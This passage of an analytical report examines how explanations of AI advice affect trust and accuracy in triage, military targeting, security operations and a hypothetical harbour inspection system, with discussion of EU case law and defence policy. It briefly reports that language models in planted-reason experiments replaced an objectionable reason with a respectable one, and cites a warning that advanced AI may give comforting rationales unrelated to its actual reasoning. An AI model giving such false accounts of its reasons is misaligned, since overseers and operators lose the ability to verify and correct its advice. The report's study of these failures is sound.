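*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of such a button, conducted for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The participants were 263 civilians without medical training, recruited mostly through Reddit. They chose between casualties in written triage scenarios, then read what a hypothetical AI had decided in similar scenarios and rated how much they trusted it. One group could open an explanation with a button, another saw it automatically, and a third had none.

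People trusted the AI more when it had made the same choice as they had, with 1.87 times the odds of a higher trust rating. Compared with people who had the button, those who saw the explanation automatically had 0.94 times the odds of a higher rating, and those who had no explanation had 0.64 times the odds. Neither difference was significant. The 0.94 estimate is also imprecise, since its standard error is consistent with values from about 0.5 to 1.6.

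Smith and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their abstract that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the AI. The interaction was not significant, and the estimated effect was larger among people who disagreed. Having no explanation, compared with having the button, multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 among people who disagreed with the AI and by about 0.90 among those who agreed.

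The pilot measured trust, not accuracy, and its scenarios came from a programme on decisions that have no right answer. The pilot also doesn't report how often people pressed the button. It therefore can't show whether explanations on request lead to better decisions, or whether people ask for them when the advice is wrong.

That second point matters most for a harbour. An officer who already agrees with the system has little reason to open the rationale, even if both are wrong. The software could open it automatically for a random sample of the cases in which she agrees. The harbour could then compare these cases with those in which it stayed closed, to see how often she changes her mind and how often she is right to do so.

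## What have trials with military and security staff found?

The triage pilot and most of the other experiments described so far used civilians. Harbour officers could respond differently from online volunteers because they have training, have seen the system make mistakes, and may have to justify a bad decision to a superior. A few researchers have run trials with soldiers, cadets, intelligence staff and network defenders. Their results conflict on whether explanations help, partly because the researchers measured different things.

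### Approving a strike on a machine's advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports the largest of these trials. The researchers built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project description written before the results, explains that participants judge intelligence about a target that comes from either AI or human analysts. The team wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human assessments because they worry about AI's limits and about who is responsible for its mistakes.

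Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially if collateral damage would be high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

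For an organisation with secrets, it matters what the extra information was. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted on his security blog in *AI for Military Support*, mentions only "explainable AI" features. A reader commented there, citing the page of the article, that the second experiment showed strike scenarios with three points of source data. If the reader is right, participants saw some of the evidence behind the recommendation, which an abstract rationale leaves out. In the harbour example, this would mean showing the officer the radar contact and the six-hour silence. The result therefore doesn't show that a phrase such as "two strong lines of evidence and one weak one" would also close the gap.

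According to the same comment, only the second experiment included this data. The comparison may therefore be between two experiments rather than between random groups within one. If so, other differences between the experiments could explain part of the change.

Comparing approval rates for human and machine recommendations can show that people don't favour the machine, but it can't show that they catch its errors. Suppose that 100 recommended strikes are all mistakes, and that people approve 60 of them when a human recommends them and 50 when a machine does. They are stricter with the machine but still approve half of its mistakes. Extra detail could close this gap by raising approval of the machine's strikes to 60, in which case ten more mistaken strikes go ahead, or by lowering approval of the human's strikes to 50, in which case ten fewer do.

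Factors other than the display also influenced approval. The commenter on Schneier's blog reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

### Cadets and a sentence about testing

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. In a task with right answers, participants had to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail.

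After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these rounds, an adviser gave its own identification after the participant answered, and the participant could keep or change their answer. Participants read on screen that the adviser was either an AI or a human analyst. They also read either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that its testing and training were still under way.

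This sentence describes the adviser's preparation in general. It gives neither a probability nor a reason for the particular answer, so it reveals very little about the mechanism.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
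| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of easy rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues define switching in two ways. The rows about testing count any difference between a person's first and final answers, whether the advice came from an AI or a human and whether or not it was correct. The last two rows count only switches to an AI's wrong answer in the easier rounds, where a person could check the picture against a guide. Elsewhere the paper gives overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice those in the table, without explaining the difference. The contrast between the two testing statements is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

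Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly reacted to the statement. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. An organisation would want its staff to respond as the cadets did if the statement about testing were true. In the experiment, however, the advice was correct or incorrect at random, regardless of the statement, so the statement couldn't help anyone tell good advice from bad. The paper doesn't report that it changed the cadets' accuracy.

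Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. Their training, which includes courses on AI, may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove this. The cadets may also have been better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between the two possible answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and was 43% male, compared with 72% of the cadets.

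General trust in AI would have been a poor guide to who followed its wrong advice. The cadets followed it less than the public did, yet scored slightly higher on a general index of trust in AI (0.61 versus 0.59). The two groups differed more on whether AI is more accurate than humans. Among the public, people who thought it was outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

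### Counting rejected advice

Rejecting sound advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

They report that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups: 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are probably far too high. The cadets' figure is 229 of 516 rounds, and 516 is roughly the number of easy rounds with AI advice of any kind. The advice was correct in about half of them (258). If all 229 cases were real rejections of correct advice, cadets must have started with the wrong answer in at least 89% of the rounds with correct advice, which is implausible for people who got 77%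 right in practice. The count almost certainly includes rounds in which the cadet had already given the correct answer and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change.

These figures can be roughly corrected by assuming that the cadets' first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in practice. They would then have disagreed at first with correct advice about 59 times and followed it about 29 of those times. They would have disagreed at first with wrong advice about 199 times and followed it 20 of those times, or 10%. On this assumption, the cadets were good at telling correct advice from wrong advice when they disagreed with it, though they still rejected half of the correct advice.

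A harbour that measures how much its officers rely on advice should therefore record their answers before they see the advice, and count only cases where the officer and the system disagreed. Otherwise, an officer who is usually right will seem to resist advice because she rarely needs it.

### Two trials in network defence

Staff in a security operations centre (SOC) monitor an organisation's computer network and sort real attacks from false alarms. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's advice to these staff. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students classified alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security company.

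Each person saw four alerts in each of the four formats. One format showed the AI's confidence as a bar. Another gave a rationale of two or three sentences that moved from an observation to a conclusion. A third gave a counterfactual, for example that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. The last showed the confidence bar and let the user open a rationale below it.

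| Format | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Confidence and optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The first and last rows approximate the harbour's choice between showing a probability alone and showing it with a rationale. Adding the rationale raised accuracy by 17 points and took less than a second longer per alert. The counterfactual did almost as well, but it mentioned a list of known threat addresses, which an attacker would very much like to know about. The rationales may also have included specific details, because they began with an observation from the alert.

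A gain of 17 points is far larger than anything in the pooled studies, and there is good reason to doubt it. Each percentage is based on 96 decisions, so the difference between the first and last rows is about 17 correct answers. A person who judges four alerts can only score 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so scores vary a lot by chance. The *F* statistic compares the differences between formats with the leftover variation. With ordinary chance variation, the accuracy figures in the table would produce an *F* of about 3, which is near the limit of significance. The paper reports 18.42 and doesn't explain how the scores could have varied so little. It also doesn't state whether the same alerts rotated through all four formats, so one format may have had easier alerts.

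Rajhans's paper doesn't report how accurate the AI was or include a group without explanations, so it is impossible to tell whether 82% was better than simply accepting the AI's advice. The trust scores come from a questionnaire and don't measure whether people trusted the AI at the right times. Rajhans describes the 23% of changed judgements as justified, but the definition covers any change after reading an explanation, even one from right to wrong. Rajhans calls the recommendations preliminary because the sample was small.

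A larger trial, reported in *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It tested explanations with 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge, who used an AI's help to decide which internet domains to block as malicious. The explanations didn't improve performance or add to the perceived workload, but users with knowledge of the field reported lower trust after using them. Participants' comments suggest that they applied their own criteria, and that seeing where the AI drew the line between safe and malicious raised doubts.

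This doesn't necessarily contradict Rajhans's result, because the best of four explanation formats may still be no better than no explanation. If analysts would also have been right 82% of the time without an explanation, then the combination of confidence and rationale didn't change their accuracy, and the other three formats lowered it. Only a trial that includes a condition with no explanation can rule this out.

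The lower trust in the ETH Zurich trial of Roch and colleagues could be a good sign if the explanations revealed real weaknesses in the AI, but decisions should then eventually improve, and they didn't in this trial. The trial could still have missed a small benefit. If the 139 people had been in just two equal groups, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, five times the average effect Haag found across many studies.

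### What analysts ask for

Roch and colleagues note that practitioners ask for understandable insight into AI decisions. This is a common finding, but most of the evidence comes from asking people what they want. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reviewed 55 papers with user studies related to security operations centres. Of these, 34 used interviews, nine used questionnaires and only seven ran a field exercise. Only 14 made clear that all their participants worked in such centres.

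From this literature, Moosmann and colleagues conclude that analysts want tools that explain the root cause of an event or why an alarm went off. These two explanations pose very different risks for an organisation with secrets. Suppose an alarm warns that a machine is probing the network for openings. The root cause may be that the machine is the company's own vulnerability scanner, running on schedule. Telling the analyst this resolves the alarm without revealing the detection rule. Explaining why the alarm went off might mean stating how many probes per minute trigger it, which would help an attacker stay below the limit. The root cause isn't entirely safe to reveal either, because an attacker who learned which machine the analysts ignore could try to take it over.

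The comments Rajhans collected also support using layers of detail. Participants found a confidence bar helpful but insufficient, and 42% said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details. They described rationales as fast and readable, but several practitioners hesitated to trust free text, while novices sometimes accepted it uncritically.

### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

Moosmann and colleagues then tested how well analysts understood their own decisions. In a working European security operations centre, they gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from its real alarms. The cases included the scheduled scan described above, an unstable wireless connection and an infected file that the security software had already isolated. For each case, the analysts decided whether the alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words.

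The 12 participants made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the root cause. If all 12 answered all six cases, that is about 60 correct decisions and 28 correct explanations, so at least 32 correct decisions came with a wrong or imprecise reason. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. Participants complained of missing information in some cases, although they had all the necessary tools.

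The study didn't involve explanations by AI, but it shows what experiments can miss when they count only correct decisions. An analyst who dismisses the scheduled scan as a developer's test has made the right decision for the wrong reason. If she then starts to treat other scans as developers' tests, she will eventually dismiss a real attack. An explanation that corrected her reason would be valuable, but an ordinary trial would record no benefit because her first decision was already right. Researchers could detect the benefit by asking for reasons as well as decisions, or by including a later case in which the wrong reason leads to the wrong decision.

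The result also affects how the harbour should use its officers' written justifications. Many organisations treat a written justification as proof that a person has checked the machine's advice. In this centre, more than half of the justifications would have been wrong or imprecise, even though most of the decisions were fine. Training a system on such reasons without checking them first would be a mistake. The study covered twelve people in one centre, so it can't establish how common the problem is elsewhere, and Moosmann and colleagues don't claim that it does.

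### Experts who improve but resist

In the trial closest to intelligence work, from the National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) studied people working with an AI agent that recommended settings for their software. Experienced professionals performed cognitive tasks more accurately when the agent's recommendations were more explainable. But people who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Those who didn't were significantly more likely to accept recommendations when the agent presented them differently each time, and a survey afterwards suggested that this was a conscious choice.

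This result is better evidence than a trust questionnaire that explanations can help professionals. It also shows why a harbour shouldn't reject a display just because its most senior officers dislike it. But the agent gave advice about software settings, which could be explained without revealing a source or a sensor, so we can't tell from this result whether explanations would still help with the sensitive parts removed. Changing how advice is presented, for example by adding an empty rationale, can also increase acceptance without improving the advice.

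An experiment published by the Australian Army Research Centre examined decisions about lethal force. The researchers observed participants in realistic simulations, whereas earlier work had relied on surveys. They found that people may give no weight to an AI tool's output, contrary to the usual assumption that they will at least consider it.

Operators may ignore advice because they distrust it or because they never read it. A better rationale might persuade a soldier who reads a warning and rejects it, but it won't help one who never looks at the screen. The harbour could distinguish the two by recording whether officers opened the display and asking them afterwards what it showed. If most of them can't remember, rewording the rationale won't help.

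### Why the results differ

| Study | What people saw | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | More detailed information, reportedly source data | Approval of strikes | AI and human advice became equally acceptable |
| Kahn and colleagues | A general statement about testing | Changed answers | Cadets responded, the public didn't |
| Rajhans | Confidence, rationale, counterfactual, or confidence with rationale | Accuracy, workload and trust | Confidence with rationale scored highest |
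| Roch and colleagues | Explanations that exposed decision boundaries | Performance, workload and trust | Lower trust, no better performance |
| Hood | More or less explainable recommendations | Accuracy and acceptance | Professionals improved, self-described experts were reluctant |
| Australian Army Research Centre | Data from an AI tool | Choices about lethal force | People may have ignored the data |

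The stakes varied widely. In the Israeli experiments, participants imagined approving strikes that could kill civilians, and their preference for human advice was strongest when the likely harm was greatest. The cadets looked at drawings of aircraft and received a little course credit for finishing, whether or not their answers were right. They treated AI and human advisers about the same. An unnecessary harbour inspection wastes some time and money, so officers deciding on one may be less wary of AI advice than soldiers deciding on a strike.

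People's prior knowledge also mattered. Members of the public in the aircraft task had little knowledge to check the advice against, so changing an answer was often reasonable. The cybersecurity users in Zurich had their own criteria, so they could disagree with the reasons an explanation gave.

None of these studies isolates the effect of adding an abstract rationale to a calibrated probability. Rajhans's trial comes closest, but the paper doesn't state whether the displayed confidence was calibrated.

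Operators may also behave differently in the field than in any of the experiments. A commenter on Schneier's blog quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* about Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected combatants. According to reports cited in the passage, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war in Gaza, and many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The commenter asks whether the participants would have been so wary of AI if nobody had been watching. Kahn and colleagues, however, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept.

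If commanders set those levels too low, or order staff to follow the system, many wrong recommendations will get through even if no individual operator is biased. An experiment on individuals can't detect this. Workload could have a similar effect. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale by contrasting a human process that finds 100 targets a year with a system that produces 50 a day. Even a sceptical officer who reviewed all 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each.

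A harbour can measure how often its officers catch wrong advice under their normal workload by adding invented vessels with wrong advice to the queue. Officers would know that these tests take place but not which vessels are invented, and the software would reveal each test before a boat left the quay. One invented vessel a day would add 2% to a queue of 50. After 100 of them, the harbour would know how often its officers catch wrong advice to within about 10 percentage points.

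## Who may see the withheld details, and when does withholding mislead?

A harbour can measure how often its officers catch wrong advice by adding invented vessels to the queue, but this won't explain why real advice goes wrong, because the cause is often in the details the screen leaves out. Somebody else has to see those details, and the officer needs a way to reach that person.

### Three levels of access

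A workable arrangement has three levels of access. The officer sees the probability and an abstract rationale. A supervisor with clearance on the same shift can open the evidence about a particular vessel, such as the informant's report or the radar track. An auditor outside the harbour's chain of command can inspect the weights, the rules and the logs, which record what the system displayed, who opened it and what they decided.

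| Person | Errors this person can find | Errors this person will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | The tracked vessel is not the one at the berth; the crew really did stop for repairs | Two reports that came from one informant |
| Supervisor | A report counted twice, an old tip, a radar track that belongs to another ship | A weight that is slightly wrong for hundreds of vessels |
| Auditor | Bias, outdated rules, rationales that don't match the mechanism, supervisors who approve everything | A mistake about today's vessel, which will have sailed |

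Some errors are visible only across many cases. Suppose officers have inspected 100 vessels rated at 70% and found contraband on 70, so the score looks calibrated. Sixty of the vessels belonged to local companies, and 48 of those (80%) carried contraband. The other 40 belonged to foreign companies, and 22 of those (55%) did. The system overstates the risk from foreign vessels, but a supervisor who opened any one file would see plausible evidence against that ship. If the cost of an inspection rises from 2 units to 3, the threshold for searching a vessel becomes 60%, and officers will keep searching foreign vessels they should let pass.

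The supervisor is most useful when the officer has information that the system lacks. Take the earlier vessel that made a detour for engine repairs. The true probability of contraband is about 19% if the detour accounts for much of the vessel's 70% score, but still 70% if the score rests on an informant. If the officer thinks these explanations are equally likely, her average estimate is about 45%. That is just above the 40% threshold, so without help she should inspect, at a cost of 2 units. If the supervisor tells her which explanation is right, half the time she can let the vessel go at an expected cost of 0.95 units, and the average cost falls to about 1.5. The supervisor's answer is therefore worth about half a unit. If holding the vessel costs 0.1 units per ten minutes, she should wait up to about 50 minutes for the answer.

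The supervisor can answer, "The repairs do not change this assessment," without disclosing the evidence. This does tell the officer that the score is based on something other than the vessel's movements.

The harbour also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers a challenge. For an inspection, the officer can go by her own best estimate. An unanswered challenge about the identity of a person targeted in a strike should stop the strike, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to treat someone as a civilian in case of doubt. Against an incoming missile there may be no time for a challenge, so the checks have to happen during testing and training.

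### Do operators need explanations?

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024) argues that explainability is valuable mainly to the people who design military AI and trace its faults, and much less to those who use it in the field. He says he isn't arguing against explainable AI.

Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on the kind of signal radar stations emit, and the soldier who fires it needs to know when it will work but not why. Other weapons operate without human oversight, so nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission, and one written beforehand would have to cover every situation the weapon might meet.

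The remaining systems, where a person approves decisions or can override them, are closest to decision support. For these systems, Wood objects that a short explanation may omit the factor the machine got wrong, while a full one takes too long to read in combat and may require a computer scientist's training. He cites Rudin's example of an image classifier that produced almost identical heatmaps as evidence that a picture showed a Siberian husky and that it showed a flute.

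Wood would rather have operators know their machine well. He compares an opaque system to a combat assault dog. The handler can't read the dog's mind but has trained with it long enough to recognise when it might misbehave, and will predict its actions better than an animal psychologist who has never met it. He worries that explainability could become a "check box", and that an organisation might give a system to people who have never worked with it because the explanations seem to make experience unnecessary.

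The pooled experiments described earlier give these doubts some support, since explanations improved accuracy by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. But the comparison between a dog and a harbour's system is imperfect. A handler sees what the dog does next, whereas an officer rarely learns what was in a vessel she let pass. An update can also change software overnight. From long experience she might learn that the system does badly in fog, but not whether today's 70% depends on a detour she knows to be innocent.

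Wood's main historical example is also open to another reading. He argues that the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner because its crew was overconfident in the combat system and had a poor interface. Kahn and colleagues used the same incident to illustrate the opposite mistake, in which the crew rejected the system's correct identification. On either account, the crew and the system worked badly together, and an explanation of the system's internals might not have helped.

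### Reasons that the law of war demands

Sullivan, who teaches at West Point, takes the opposite view in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). He argues that commanders can't meet their legal duties if they don't know what a machine's output is based on. He considers three such duties.

Distinction means telling military targets from civilians. The hard cases are civilians who take a direct part in the fighting. For these, a US naval handbook calls for combatants to make an honest determination based on all the relevant facts available, which a commander can hardly do without knowing the facts behind the advice. Proportionality means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage. Software may estimate the harm well, but the advantage depends on the wider campaign and keeps changing, and Germany's position is that it cannot be calculated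 in the abstract. Precautions include verifying that the target is a military objective, which is difficult without the information used to identify it as one.

Sullivan accepts that the workings of targeting systems should stay highly classified, but he is concerned about a commander who has every clearance and still can't understand the output.

Much of the dispute with Wood is about what an explanation contains. Suppose software rates a man as 90% likely to be a fighter because his phone often contacts known fighters. He might be a fighter or the doctor who treats them, and a commander who sees the call records can ask which. The model's weights wouldn't help her, which fits Wood's view that operators don't need to understand the internals. But an abstract rationale such as "pattern of communications" wouldn't help her either, because she couldn't verify anything with it. So a probability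 and a short rationale are not enough for whoever decides on an attack, who has to see the evidence or share the decision with someone who does. An unnecessary harbour inspection does far less harm, so the officer can reasonably act on less information.

*Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency and military AI, points to a lack of clear guidelines on how much a commander must understand.

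### Agreement between machines as a substitute

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, go further than Wood. They expect advanced AI to recommend brilliant strategies that are impossible to explain properly, and they warn that such a system may offer a comforting rationale with little connection to how it reached its answer. They propose that several independently developed AIs analyse the same problem. Advice would go directly to the commander only if the systems agreed, and a human would step in if they didn't. The proposal is based on field artillery, where a mission goes ahead only if independently calculated firing data match.

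This would suit a secretive organisation, since "three systems agree" reveals almost nothing about sources. The value of agreement depends on whether the systems make different mistakes. Suppose two systems each give the wrong yes-or-no answer for 10 vessels in 100. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 82 vessels and be wrong about one of those. If half of each system's errors are on the same vessels as the other's, they will agree on 90 and be wrong about five. Leading language models tend to fail on the same questions, as an earlier section described. A smuggler who deceives the radar that feeds both systems will also make them agree on the wrong answer.

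Agreement also can't replace the evidence a commander needs to verify a target. Hill and Blair's argument is about strategic advice from very capable systems, but a harbour model with 20 weights is easy to explain, and secrecy is the only obstacle.

### Secrecy that protects mistakes

Withholding details can hide an organisation's errors as well as protect its sources. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* describes a "double black box" in which the AI is opaque and the military is secretive, so outsiders have trouble verifying anything.

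A civilian dispute shows how a claim of secrecy can conceal false information. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had. But the score it had given her indicated very good credit, and it had told her that certain social and demographic data carried equal weight. According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Austrian court that referred the case saw clear indications that this information was false. The customer could notice the contradiction only because she knew she had been refused, whereas an officer who receives a false explanation of advice about a vessel may have nothing to compare it with.

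The usual reply is that an independent reviewer can find such errors without publishing the secrets. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who both work on data science for the Dutch defence ministry, suggest that companies could keep their systems closed to the general market but let trusted government partners audit them under strict contracts. They add that armed forces need enough expertise of their own to judge what they are shown.

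The reviewer must also choose which cases to examine. If 2% of a harbour's rationales misstate the main reason, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. A sample the harbour chose could easily include none. At 50 vessels a day, 2% would be 365 false rationales a year.

Independent review therefore only partly answers the objection. If the logs are complete, an auditor can find double counting, false rationales and the bias against foreign vessels. But she can't tell whether ships that nobody searched were carrying contraband, and she usually reviews a case after the harm is done.

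### What European courts let people see

Like the operator, someone whom officers stop, search or refuse has a claim to an explanation and may want one. The operator needs it to decide whether to follow the advice, while the affected person needs it to decide whether to challenge the result.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about airline passenger records, the Court of Justice gave different people different levels of access to secret screening rules. EU countries compare these records with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. When the software reports a match, staff must review it individually before passing it to the police or another competent authority.

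| Person or body | Access to the screening criteria |
|---|---|
| Passenger, before going to court | Must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, but need not see them |
| Passenger, in court | Can examine the criteria and all the evidence, except where there is a threat to State security |
| Court | Can examine everything |
| Data protection officer | Has access to the criteria and the databases |
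| National supervisory authority | Can investigate the criteria and the databases |

This closely resembles the three levels proposed for the harbour, with a court added at the top. The ruling also requires countries to give the staff who review matches clear and objective criteria, and to keep records of the processing, including the human review. The screening criteria must consider circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as those against.

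The Court was stricter about machine learning, ruling that the requirement for "pre-determined" criteria excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. One reason was that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had reported a match, which could make the human review pointless. The ruling somewhat supports Sullivan's view that human approval needs an intelligible basis, though it comes from a different field of law.

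In the credit case, the Court of Justice held that people subject to a fully automated decision have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". A complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't satisfy this, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency thinks the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A country can't rule out access in advance for all such cases.

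A harbour can't apply this ruling directly, because it concerned trade secrets and a data protection law on decisions made solely by machine, not state secrets or advice to an officer. The suggested explanation is also a counterfactual, which is among the most useful things a smuggler could learn. But the word "actually" applies in any setting, so an explanation may be simple as long as it describes what the system really did.

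*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen and Elkin-Koren, 2023) questions whether a right to an explanation benefits the people who receive one. It concludes that explanations for end users fail to serve most of the legal purposes of giving reasons, and that people or machines could use them to manipulate their readers. This is a reason to give the reviewing body the full details even when the affected person gets a summary.

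In war, the duty to explain decisions to the people they affect is much narrower. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that a military doesn't owe its adversaries explanations, since these would defeat its aims, but should explain its AI-assisted decisions to representatives of the civilians it protects. A parliamentary committee meeting in private could receive these explanations.

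### The AI Act and defence policy

The EU's AI Act treats some systems used by police and border authorities as high-risk. Developers of these systems must give the organisations using them the information needed to interpret the output, including accuracy and known limits. The people overseeing the system must be able to disregard its output and must be aware of automation bias. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act exempts the sensitive operational data of law-enforcement authorities from some reporting duties. The duties for high-risk uses of this kind apply from 2 December 2027, after a postponement.

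The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. It could therefore cover a border agency's screening tool but not a similar tool at an intelligence agency.

For the armed forces, the main documents are policies rather than detailed law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts that US policy requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase doesn't specify what they must see on a screen. In 2022, Britain's defence ministry adopted the principle that the relevant people should appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, which also allows different levels of access.

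NATO's first AI strategy made "Explainability and Traceability" a core principle. Sullivan notes in a Lieber Institute article that the revised strategy repeats the commitment to its principles but sets no goals for explainability. The Political Declaration on military AI that the United States and other countries adopted in 2023 doesn't mention explainability. It calls for methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are "transparent and auditable". Sullivan regards this as a retreat. The declaration does put more weight on the auditor than on the operator, roughly as Wood recommends, but a commander can't learn from an audit of the documentation why the software chose a particular building.

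### Language models that keep secrets

Developers of language models have to decide how a model may refuse a question. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, held that declining to answer isn't inherently dishonest. They told models not to lie directly about certain confidential information, such as hidden instructions, but to protect it even if the reply could seem misleading, when no better option existed.

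Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also lets them decline to share confidential instructions. It says Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, and should tell users what it can't help with even if it can't say why. This last rule is particularly useful to an operator, who then knows to ask a supervisor.

Both documents distinguish silence from lying, but OpenAI's was somewhat more permissive of replies that mislead without stating anything false. Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. In the experiments with planted reasons described earlier, models often replaced an objectionable reason with a respectable one. Anthropic's constitution also doesn't fully cover some models built for specialised uses, so a defence customer should find out which rules apply to the model it buys.

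### A test for misleading omissions

An officer's decision depends on the probability the system gives her and on whether anything she knows should change it. The system may withhold a reason if the display makes the omission clear, because the probability is still sound and she knows that she can't judge alone whether to adjust it. The system must not invent a reason, because that leads her to misjudge whether to adjust the probability, or overstate its confidence, because that makes the probability itself wrong.

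In the earlier example, the vessel's 70% score rests mostly on an informant's tip and would still be 68% without the paperwork. The officer discovers the clerk's mistake in the cargo weight and asks whether the advice still stands.

| Reply | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "About 68%. The paperwork mattered little. This screen cannot show the main evidence, but your supervisor can see it." | Passes | She knows the effect of her discovery, that something is missing and whom to ask |
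| "Unusual paperwork raised this vessel's score." | Fails | True, but she will take the paperwork for the main reason |
| "This screen cannot show the main evidence, but the system is 95% certain." | Fails | The omission is clear, but the confidence is false |

The second reply would probably lead her to let the vessel go, at an expected cost of 3.4 units, compared with 2 for an inspection. The third reply does no harm on an ordinary day, because she should inspect at either 68% or 95%. On the morning with the sick crew, when the threshold is 80%, it would lead her to inspect a vessel that she should let pass.

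A notice that evidence is missing can itself reveal sensitive information, as a rare phrase in a rationale can. The notice should therefore cover secret sensors and partner agencies as well as informants. The harbour could show it on every screen, but the officer would then learn nothing from it. If even the broader notice is too dangerous, the harbour should show only the probability for all vessels, so that officers don't see some reasons and assume the main one is among them.

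Whenever the system withholds a reason, it should log that reason and the rule it applied. The auditor can then check that the omission protected an informant rather than hid a mistake.
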